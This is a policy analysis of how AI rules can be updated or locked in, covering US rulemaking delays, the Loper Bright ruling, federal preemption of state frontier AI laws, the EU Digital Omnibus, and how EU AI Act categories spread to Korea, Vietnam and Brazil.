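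In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) checked these predictions against the records of the Department of the Interior, which manages national parks, public land and endangered species. They matched 2,792 proposals from 1950 to 1990 with the final rules that followed, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after.

| Interior Department rules | Proposals up to 1975 | Proposals from 1976 to 1990 |
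|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within one year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Time until 90% were final | About one year | About two years |
| Proposals that became rules | 89% | 88% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

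Rules did become slower, as McGarity had said. But the department issued over 50 percent more of them a year in the later period, abandoned hardly any more proposals than before, and did not turn to informal substitutes. Only 17 rules took five years or longer. Some of the extra time went into better explanations. The Park Service dismissed public comments on one rule in half a sentence in 1959, but in 1986 it used nearly 6,000 words to summarise and answer comments on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, covered every federal agency that wrote rules between 1983 and 2006 and also found little support for McGarity's argument.

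Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, disagreed in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He argued that the right test is whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets, and that they rarely do.

GAO's figures include the years of preparation before a proposal, while Yackee and Yackee measured only from the proposal's publication. Their figures therefore leave out earlier delays, as well as rules that officials never proposed because they expected trouble. GAO's average covers only finished standards, so it leaves out cases like OSHA's silica standard, which was in progress by 1997 but not issued until 2016. OSHA is also unusually slow. It takes about 50 percent longer than the EPA to set a standard, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. The Interior Department issued about 66 rules a year, many of them routine, while OSHA finished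 about two.

The Interior figures most relevant to AI are those of the Fish and Wildlife Service. After 1973, it finished slightly less than 60 percent of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with virtually all of its other rules. Endangered species rules often depend on disputed scientific evidence, and a rule on how to measure whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon would raise the same kind of dispute. AI rules are therefore likely to take longer than the average Interior rule, though not necessarily as long as OSHA's.

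Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress had set time limits for nine of the 58 standards GAO studied, and OSHA finished these in about half the time on average. Pierce notes that agencies usually miss deadlines, but an agency that misses one can still finish sooner than it otherwise would. Nine cases are weak evidence that the deadlines caused the difference, though, because Congress may have set them mainly for standards that already had strong support.

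### Reinterpreting a technical term

An agency can sometimes update a rule by reading the same statute differently. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, and the agency could later adopt a different one. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it ever since. This favours an agency's first interpretation over later ones.

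The Federal Communications Commission classified broadband as a lightly regulated "information service" in 2002, changed it to a heavily regulated "telecommunications service" in 2015, switched back in 2017 and reversed itself again in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and ruled that broadband is an information service. Unless a court overturns that ruling, only Congress can change the classification.

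*Loper Bright* makes a law's meaning more stable, but it also makes a mistaken reading harder to correct. Suppose a federal AI law left unclear, as California's does, whether computation used to generate training data counts towards its compute threshold. A court's answer would bind the Department of Commerce even after developers had changed how they train models. Congress can avoid this by expressly giving the agency power to define a term or set a number, because agencies can still use discretion that a statute clearly grants them. Courts also still defer to agencies on many questions of fact, such as whether an evaluation predicts real danger. The ruling does not apply to state courts interpreting state law.

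President Trump's orders push agencies to loosen rules rather than tighten them. Under a January 2025 order, an agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal. A stricter AI standard would therefore require cuts to other rules, while a looser one could count as a cut. In April 2025, Trump also told agencies to repeal rules that conflict with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, without public comment where the law allows it.

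Courts also review repeals. The Supreme Court endorsed hard look review in a 1983 case about the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and it found the administration's reasons inadequate. Ossification can therefore protect a final rule, whether it is strict or lax.

### A proposal that disappeared

A rule is much easier to drop before it is final. In September 2024, more than ten months after President Biden's executive order on AI, the Department of Commerce proposed that frontier developers report every three months on their largest training runs, their safety tests and how they protect model weights. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 131 days after the proposal, and Commerce never issued a final rule. Even among the Interior Department's rules after 1975, fewer than half became final within 200 days.

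If Commerce had finished the rule before the new administration took office, the administration would have had to publish another rule to repeal it and defend its reasons. Trump's revocation of the order did not affect the Defense Production Act, the statute Commerce had relied on. A later administration could try again for as long as Congress keeps that power in force, but it would have to start from the beginning. Because rulemaking is slow, the proposal was still unfinished and easy to drop, so a president who wants lasting rules from an agency has to start early in a term.

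### Faster tools in New York and Europe

New York's new AI office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, will have a shorter procedure. A state agency publishes its proposal, takes comments for at least 60 days, and must then adopt or revise the rule within a year or start again. The department has already used this procedure to update its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. It proposed major changes in November 2022, revised them in June 2023 and adopted them that November. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) reports a survey of 1,460 state agency leaders, whose responses suggest that state agencies in general issue plenty of rules, although officials may misjudge their own speed.

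New York's office will probably be limited more by its powers than by its procedure. The RAISE Act lets it add reporting duties, but a rule setting a level of safety could be challenged as a policy choice that belongs to the legislature. New York's highest court struck down a ban on smoking in many indoor public places on that ground in 1987, after health officials had imposed it. The office also works for the governor, and Hochul replaced the stricter text.

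The EU's AI Act gives officials several ways to update the rules for frontier models, and the table includes New York's procedure for comparison.

| Tool | Who makes the change | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, which either body can extend by three | Binding |
| Commission guidelines | Commission | No fixed period; the 2025 guidelines took about three months from the start of consultation | Show how the Commission reads the Act, but do not bind courts |
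| Code of Practice | Independent experts draft it with developers and others, and the Commission assesses it | About nine months for the first version | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply |
| Amendment of the AI Act | Parliament and the Council, on the Commission's proposal | About eight months for the Digital Omnibus | Binding |
| New York rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services | At least 60 days for comments | Binding |

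A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament blocks it with a majority of all its members or the Council, which represents the national governments, blocks it with a large majority. The Commission can use these acts to adjust the compute threshold, the indicators for the most capable models and the documents that developers must keep. This gives it a good chance of correcting details, but it can't change the essential parts of the law, so it could not move to a stricter stage of regulation, such as compulsory outside audits or an approval regime.

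The Code of Practice is the most flexible of the EU's binding and voluntary tools, but it still came out ten weeks after its May 2025 deadline. Until this year, the Commission could pass a formal act giving a code legal force across the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, and with it the risk that revising the Code would require amending such an act. Developers who refuse to sign can still show compliance in other ways.

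### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has also shown that a legislature can amend an AI law quickly. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the new law took effect on 27 July, less than two years after the Act itself did.

The main reason was that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for safety components in products. The standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were some of the national authorities meant to supervise them. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the resulting pressure on legislators to finish before August, after a dispute over products that already had their own safety laws had delayed the deal.

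The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made these changes, among others:

- It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products.
- It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban applies to systems intended for this purpose and to those without adequate safeguards.
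- It replaced companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their training.
- It gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines.

The postponement may also have a lasting effect. High-risk systems that are on the market before the requirements start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 will therefore avoid requirements that would have applied to it under the original date. Many AI systems change often enough to lose the exemption quickly, but the exemption gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

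The legislators left the duties of general-purpose model developers almost unchanged, including the compute threshold and the Commission's power to change it. Fazlioglu points out in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that they also kept the Act's overall structure and its division of AI systems by risk. By then, the developers' duties had applied for almost a year, and most large developers had signed the Code of Practice.

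The Omnibus therefore shows that EU legislators can correct a mandate quickly before it applies, when many companies want relief and few have finished paying to comply. It is weaker evidence about how easily they could change duties that developers already follow. Parliament and the Council also tightened parts of the law by adding the new bans while negotiating over the Commission's proposal.

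## Federal preemption of state AI laws

The EU has a single AI Act, which its legislators can amend. In the United States, three states have frontier AI laws and Congress has passed none, so people there also disagree about who should write the rules. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, and Congress can use this power, called preemption, to keep states out of a subject altogether. Whether states can add more frontier AI rules depends on whether Congress chooses preemption and, if so, which kind.

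### Ceiling, floor and conflict

A ceiling bars states from going further than federal law. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, included one. It would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. If California had required developers to test models for dangerous abilities during training, it would have had to stop enforcing that rule.

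A federal floor bars only weaker state rules. Trahan's outline of 19 November takes this approach. Under it, Illinois could keep its yearly audits and make them stricter, while developers in a state with weaker rules, or none, would have to meet the federal ones.

Conflict preemption applies even if Congress has said nothing about state law. If federal security officials ordered a developer to keep a flaw in its model secret while a state law required the developer to publish it, the company could not obey both. The state law would be preempted on that point and otherwise stay in force.

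Courts may also set aside a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, which is a vaguer test. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a policy statement that applies conflict preemption to state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act is implicitly preempted under the statement wherever it conflicts with "a federal regulatory scheme". The theory is weak because Congress has not enacted one for AI, so the FTC would have to rely on its general powers over business practices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

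### How a ceiling cuts off upgrades

If Congress enacted the contents of California's SB 53 as a ceiling on state regulation, Illinois could no longer require audits, and New York's new office could no longer add reporting duties. If a serious incident then showed that published safety frameworks were not enough, only Congress could respond with stronger rules. Similarly, the law that created the first federal cigarette warning barred states from requiring other health warnings on cigarette packs.

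Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten states and Congress would each have a 10 percent chance of passing a stricter law after danger became plain. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of them acted would be 1 − 0.9^11, or about 69 percent. Under a federal ceiling, only Congress could act, so the chance would be 10 percent. In the earlier example comparing waiting with an early mandate, these chances make the loss from waiting about 9.6 without a ceiling and 20.2 with one. The loss from a perfect mandate that the legislature could certainly repeal is 12, so a ceiling could turn waiting from the better choice into the worse one.

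The calculation overstates the effect because the same companies lobby every legislature, so states tend to succeed or fail together. It also assumes one state's law changes how developers behave everywhere, which is plausible for a safety framework but less plausible for a rule about a product that a company can withdraw from that state.

Having more legislatures at work also makes it more likely that one of them will write a poor test into law and that every large developer will have to follow it. A federal ceiling reduces that risk. But a state can repeal its own mistake, as Colorado did, while a mistake in a federal ceiling or floor would last until Congress corrected it. A floor therefore protects well against rules that are too light, but offers little protection against rules that require the wrong thing.

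### Attempts to override state laws

Supporters of preemption have tried to get it through Congress, the White House and the FTC.

| Measure | Date | Effect on states | Duration | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the federal budget bill | July 2025 | Ceiling, with no federal AI rules in its place | 10 years | Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | Until a president revokes it | In force |
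| White House legislative framework | March 2026 | Asks Congress for one light national standard | Not applicable | Recommendation |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Ceiling on laws about model development | 3 years | Sponsors replaced it |
| FTC policy statement | July 2026 | Claims conflict preemption | No end date | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) | July 2026 | Ceiling in three fields | No end date | In committee; under revision |
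| Trahan's outline | November 2026 | Floor | Not known | Full text unpublished |

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the measure's main supporter in the Senate, voted with the majority once he had lost. But the opposition did cross party lines. Seventeen Republican governors had asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, partly because their own states had passed AI laws.

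President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) objects that differing state rules are hard on start-ups, that Colorado's law might force models to give false results, and that some states regulate activity beyond their borders. The third objection has been harder to win in court since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the pork came from other states.

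An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an order that puts pressure on states instead. It requires the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, and the Secretary of Commerce to list state laws that conflict with national policy. States with such laws would lose their share of federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks.

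The administration can stop a state bill without a lawsuit, as it did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would also have had to publish a plan for protecting children. The bill would have given employees who reported problems a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill went no further, although it resembled laws already enacted elsewhere. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

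The White House's March framework asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The June draft went further on substance, combining the freeze on state laws with federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and outside verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned the states' floor into a federal ceiling, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), called it a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". That overstates industry's enthusiasm, since the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported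 opposition from industry groups as well as from labour and civil society.

### What Section 9(b) would bar

In July the sponsors replaced the general freeze with Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act. Its ban on "new substantive obligations" covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Four exceptions would let states keep generally applicable laws, regulate companies and people that use AI, protect minors, and decide how their own agencies buy and use it. The ban would cover most of HB 286, but Utah could still require the child protection plans.

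The word "new" could refer to obligations that states adopt after the federal Act or to obligations that go beyond the federal ones. Only the first reading would leave the laws of California, New York and Illinois alone. The sponsors' summary, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the clause is "aimed at" the frontier laws of all three states. But the July text omits the June draft's wording that barred states from continuing existing laws. A developer could use the summary to challenge the Illinois audits, and Illinois could point to the change in wording. Under either reading, the compulsory verification that Governor Newsom's advisers recommended in November would probably count as new.

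The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. The U.S. House text applies those duties to developers of models above 10^26 operations, while Section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys one. If thieves stole a smaller company's model weights, the company would have no federal duty to report the theft, and no state could newly require a report. The gap could widen, because officials could raise the federal compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The gap is less certain for transparency and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

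Section 9 also has no separate start date, so it would presumably preempt state laws at once, whereas large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked Congress to wait until the federal replacements were ready before overriding state laws, according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors would give up little by making that change, and it would protect states if officials took longer than the 180 days the bill allows for writing the main rules.

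States would keep two important powers. Their attorneys general could choose to receive reports under the Act and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. Section 9(b) also does not clearly stop a state from banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature voted to do in 2025, as long as the state does not require developers to seek approval first. Developers would argue that such a ban still involves an outside assessment of their safeguards. Courts would have to decide, but a state that wanted to go further than disclosure might find a ban easier to defend than an audit requirement.

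### The case for one rule

The most widely quoted estimate of what state laws cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA's members would benefit from preemption, and no independent source has confirmed the estimate.

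The estimate also has little bearing on frontier laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but most of these do not concern training the most capable models. California's SB 53 was the only frontier law in force at the start of 2026. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions, and the main duties in their laws apply to companies with large revenues. Preempting these three laws would save large developers some paperwork, but would not produce anything close to $600 billion.

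Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, made a stronger argument about contradictory rules at a conference on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of laws that require age verification while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He added that compliance costs might lead small companies to withdraw from some states. These are real problems, but they concern online child safety, which Section 9 would leave to the states. Frontier laws could still contradict each other, for instance if one state required developers to publish test results that another wanted kept secret, but so far the three laws are too similar for this.

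The best argument for a national rule is that a frontier model can harm people far from where its developer works. A state with lax rules exposes people in other states to that risk, and a federal minimum standard would be enough to address this. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agreed at the conference that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A state with strict rules can also slow a technology that the whole country uses, although only its own residents elect its legislators. Preventing that would require a federal limit on how strict state rules can be, and how serious the problem is depends on how strict the states become.

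Opponents of a ceiling argue that AI changes quickly and that Congress can learn from state laws. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Recent history supports his point about speed, since no state had a frontier law in December 2023 and three had one by July 2026. He and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the June freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state measures. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, said at the conference that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have already partly done so. AVERI described the bill as building on state regulations "in many ways", and the sponsors could not have built on them if the 2025 moratorium had passed.

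### Whether temporary preemption ends

The June draft would have frozen state laws for three years unless Congress renewed the freeze. Two earlier cases suggest that such limits are hard to enforce.

In October 1998 Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years. The ban lapsed briefly in 2001 and for about a year from November 2003, but Congress renewed it both times. After several more extensions, Congress made it permanent in February 2016. By then, letting it expire would have looked to voters like a new tax on their internet bills. States that already taxed internet access in 1998 could continue at first, but the 2016 law ended this exemption in 2020. Congress could likewise remove any protection that the word "new" in Section 9(b) gives to older laws.

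Credit reporting followed a similar course more quickly. In 1996 Congress barred states from adding their own rules on several subjects, such as how credit bureaus must handle disputed entries. The bar was due to end on 1 January 2004. Lenders argued that a national credit market needed uniform rules, and in December 2003 Congress made the bar permanent. In return, consumers got benefits including a free annual credit report, which several states already required. The deadline therefore gave consumer groups some bargaining power in that one negotiation.

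Some temporary preemption does end. In 1980 Congress overrode state limits on interest rates for large business and farm loans, and the override expired three years later. By then banks' standard lending rate had fallen from 20 percent to about 10 percent, so lenders had less reason to ask for an extension. Three cases are too few to show how often temporary preemption is extended, and people tend to remember the temporary measures that lasted. But in all three, the outcome depended on whether the companies that benefited still wanted the protection when it was due to end, and AI developers probably would.

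Unlike these laws, the June draft set its federal duties on transparency and outside verification to lapse on the same day as the freeze. If Congress had done nothing, developers would have faced state laws again and safety advocates would have lost the federal audits, so both groups would have had a reason to seek renewal. That would have made a permanent freeze more likely, though it would also have given advocates a chance to demand stronger federal duties. Legislators would have had little evidence to inform their decision, because the first audits were not due until a year after the law passed. The July bill removed the time limit from both the freeze and the federal duties, so states would have had to persuade Congress to restore their powers.

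### California's emissions waiver

Congress has also tried a compromise between a ceiling and a floor. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but made an exception for California, which had regulated first because of the smog in Los Angeles. California must apply for a waiver, which the Environmental Protection Agency must grant unless it finds one of three faults, such as that the state doesn't need its own standards to deal with "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

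This kept one state free to go further, and national rules have often followed it. California passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars in 2002, and federal regulators adopted national limits in 2010. A similar arrangement for AI would address much of the industry's objection to fifty different rules while still letting one state try improvements that national rules could adopt. It would also limit the harm from a bad rule, since other states would not have to copy it. Choosing the state would be difficult, though, because California has most of the developers but has so far required less than Illinois.

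The waiver also shows how much this freedom depends on Washington. EPA refused California's greenhouse gas waiver in 2008 and granted it in 2009, then withdrew a later one in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled three more, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California sued. An AI law that let states go further only with federal permission would be open to the same reversals, whereas states would not need permission to exceed an ordinary federal floor.

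### A floor in the new Congress

Trahan's November outline would turn Section 9(b) into a floor. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors. Deciding which state laws are "more protective" will be hard. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injure somebody, while federal law might allow 15 days but cover near misses. Both duties could survive if judges compared the laws provision by provision, but developers could sue over every difference if judges compared them as a whole.

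The November elections help Trahan, but her bill would still need Republican votes. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support hers. If Trump vetoed it, an override with everyone voting would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Before the election, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preempting state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. A federal floor now needs one too. Obernolte, whose Republican support made the July bill bipartisan, has not accepted the change, and the industry would gain less from a floor because states could still set stricter rules.

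At the December conference, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Until Congress acts, states can continue to add rules, but they risk lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, which makes stricter bills more likely, though Democratic governors in California and New York have rejected or rewritten such bills.

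## How early AI categories spread between countries

No government can impose one AI rule on all the others, so a category such as "high-risk AI" spreads between countries by one of two routes. A company that must meet a strict rule in one large market may sell the same product everywhere because two versions would cost more, or a foreign legislature may copy the rule's text into its own law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern the Brussels effect in 2012, after EU rules such as those on chemicals and privacy had spread in both ways. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied her theory to the first draft of the EU's AI Act and tentatively predicted that parts of it would spread by both routes, which would also make its mistakes harder to correct.

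### One product for every market

Siegmann and Anderljung think companies are most likely to apply an EU rule worldwide if the EU market is too large to abandon, the rule is stricter than others, regulators can enforce it, and a second version of the product would be expensive. If a second version costs *F* a year to maintain, and meeting the EU rule costs an extra *c* for each of *n* customers outside the EU, who would each pay an extra *v* for a compliant product, then selling one version is cheaper when *F* is greater than *n* × (*c* − *v*). For example, if *F* is $5 million, *c* is $3 and *v* is $1, one version is cheaper as long as the company has fewer than 2.5 million customers outside the EU.

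Rules with one-off costs, such as requirements to manage risks during design, are likely to spread because following them in another country adds almost no cost. A label telling people they are talking to a chatbot is easy to switch off outside the EU, so it spreads only if customers elsewhere want it.

Large developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before the EU's duties applied, so similar behaviour everywhere doesn't show that Brussels caused it. Companies might still apply EU rules to a frontier model worldwide, since a second training run is expensive. But they can also keep a model out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its new multimodal Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance with Korean rules before launching there, which suggests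 that they still adapt country by country.

The high-risk rules also have a small direct reach. Siegmann and Anderljung cited estimates that the rules would cover 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, and that the EU accounts for 5 to 20 percent of world spending on AI. By these estimates, the rules would cover between 0.25 and 3 percent of world spending. The EU has postponed the rules, so nobody can yet observe whether companies will also apply them outside the EU.

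### What four other texts borrowed

A country may copy a law because it looks like a good model, because an international body promotes it, because companies that already comply lobby for it, or because the EU offers something in return. Little evidence supports the lobbying explanation. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear example, an EU environmental scheme that companies and green groups helped turn into an international standard in 1996. The EU's privacy law spread partly because countries with similar protections can receive Europeans' personal data more freely. The AI Act offers foreign governments no comparable reward.

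| Text | Status | Risk tiers | High-risk list | Compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Banned, high risk, disclosure duties, everything else | Eight areas in an annex, plus safety parts of regulated products | 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period | High-impact or not; no bans | Ten areas in the Act, others by decree | 10^26, by decree |
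| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Passed 10 December 2025; in force since 1 March 2026 | High, medium and low, with a separate list of banned acts | Left to the Prime Minister | None in the law |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house | "Excessive" (banned), high, everything else | In the bill, close to the EU's | No number, but duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
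| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024; takes effect only after five ratifications | None; measures depend on how severe and likely the harm is | None | None |

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the risk-based approach to spread, and it did. They were less sure that the list of high-risk uses would spread, and Korea's list matches the EU's only in part. According to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, Korea's list includes energy, health care, hiring, loans and student assessment, as the EU's does. But it doesn't name border control, courts or elections, and it covers student assessment only up to secondary school. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that democracies might copy some of the EU's bans, which Brazil's Senate did but Korea's National Assembly did not. They expected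 Brazil to regulate sector by sector, but its Senate passed a bill much closer to the European model.

Korea used the American compute threshold rather than the European one. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the Act left the number to a decree, and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the ministry set it at 10^26. The threshold took effect in Korea a year after President Trump revoked the order it came from. A legal commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, compares the scope of Korea's article on large models with that of California's vetoed SB 1047.

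IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as following those of the EU and Colorado. But Siegmann and Anderljung warn that similarity doesn't prove influence, since governments facing the same problem may choose the same solution. The most widely shared wording originated outside the EU. The EU Act, the Council of Europe convention and Korea's Act all define an AI system in terms close to those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

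### Lighter laws and American pressure

Other governments did not copy the EU's tiers. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use, with no list of high-risk systems and no fines. Canada's bill on "high-impact" systems lapsed when its Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. China started writing its own rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media before the EU Act passed. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that about a hundred countries had joined none of the seven main international AI initiatives. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven.

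The Trump administration has also pressed allies to deregulate, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because American law would not be the strictest. Strictness matters for products, since one that meets a strict rule usually meets a lax one too, but a government can also spread light regulation through trade negotiations.

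It is hard to tell how much this pressure has achieved. In a joint statement on trade in November 2025, Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. The statement mentioned platform rules and network fees, but not the AI Basic Act, which took effect on schedule two months later.

### Why a copied category can be hard to change

A category that several countries share becomes hard to drop, much like a definition that several American states share. Standards bodies write technical standards for it, software companies sell tools that sort clients' systems into its tiers, and exporters want their trading partners to keep it.

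A copied rule also stays the same when the original changes. This matters more if the country copied the rule before anyone knew whether it worked. Siegmann and Anderljung borrow a distinction between learning, which is adopting a rule after it has succeeded elsewhere, and imitation, which is adopting it before there are results. The laws of Korea and Vietnam are imitation, since no company has yet had to meet the EU's high-risk duties.

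A country that copies the EU AI Act may get its duties without the details that make them usable. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) says that the Act defines outcomes, and that technical standards, which were late, were supposed to tell companies how to achieve them. The law that postponed the Act's duties also clarified some of its categories, but foreign laws don't automatically receive those corrections. For example, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that an AI feature used only for convenience or quality control no longer risks counting as a safety component, unless its failure could endanger people.

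Korea's list of high-risk areas is in one respect harder to narrow than the EU list it drew on. The European Commission can add uses to the EU's high-risk annex and, under certain conditions, remove them. Korea's government can add areas by decree, but only the National Assembly can remove any of the ten already listed, because they are in the Act itself. Korea's compute threshold is easier to change because it is set by decree, which the government can amend.

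A statute can preserve a borrowed name once the original has changed. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, Korea created one too and wrote it into its Act. Both original institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) still provides for an "AI Safety Institute" in Article 12, and changing the name would require an amendment. That is a low barrier. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that the National Assembly renamed another body, the national AI committee, before the Act took effect.

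Korea's legislators are also likely to keep building on the Act. On 6 November 2026 the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). This makes the Act's categories the starting point for later legislation, though not permanent.

### Whether the copiers followed the EU's delay

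If foreign AI laws depended closely on the EU's, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the duties for high-risk systems should have led countries that copied the EU to postpone theirs too.

Korea had already relaxed its own timetable. On 17 September 2025, two months before the Commission's proposal, its science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The duties still took effect in January 2026, but the ministry promised not to investigate or fine companies at first. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, officials might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions, so Korea's timetable could still come to depend on standards that others write.

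Vietnam did not follow the EU's delay of its high-risk rules either. Its National Assembly passed the AI law three weeks after the European Commission proposed the delay, and the law took effect the following March. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. A company launching a new high-risk system therefore had duties in Vietnam 21 months before it would have them in the EU. Colorado, the first US state to adopt similar categories, postponed its law before the EU did and then replaced it.

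*South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) argues that a country that regulates first cannot learn from others' mistakes. Korea copied much of its approach from the EU, but applied it first because the EU's timetable was slow. Countries that copy a law may therefore test it for the original lawmakers, which would help the EU if it paid attention to the results.

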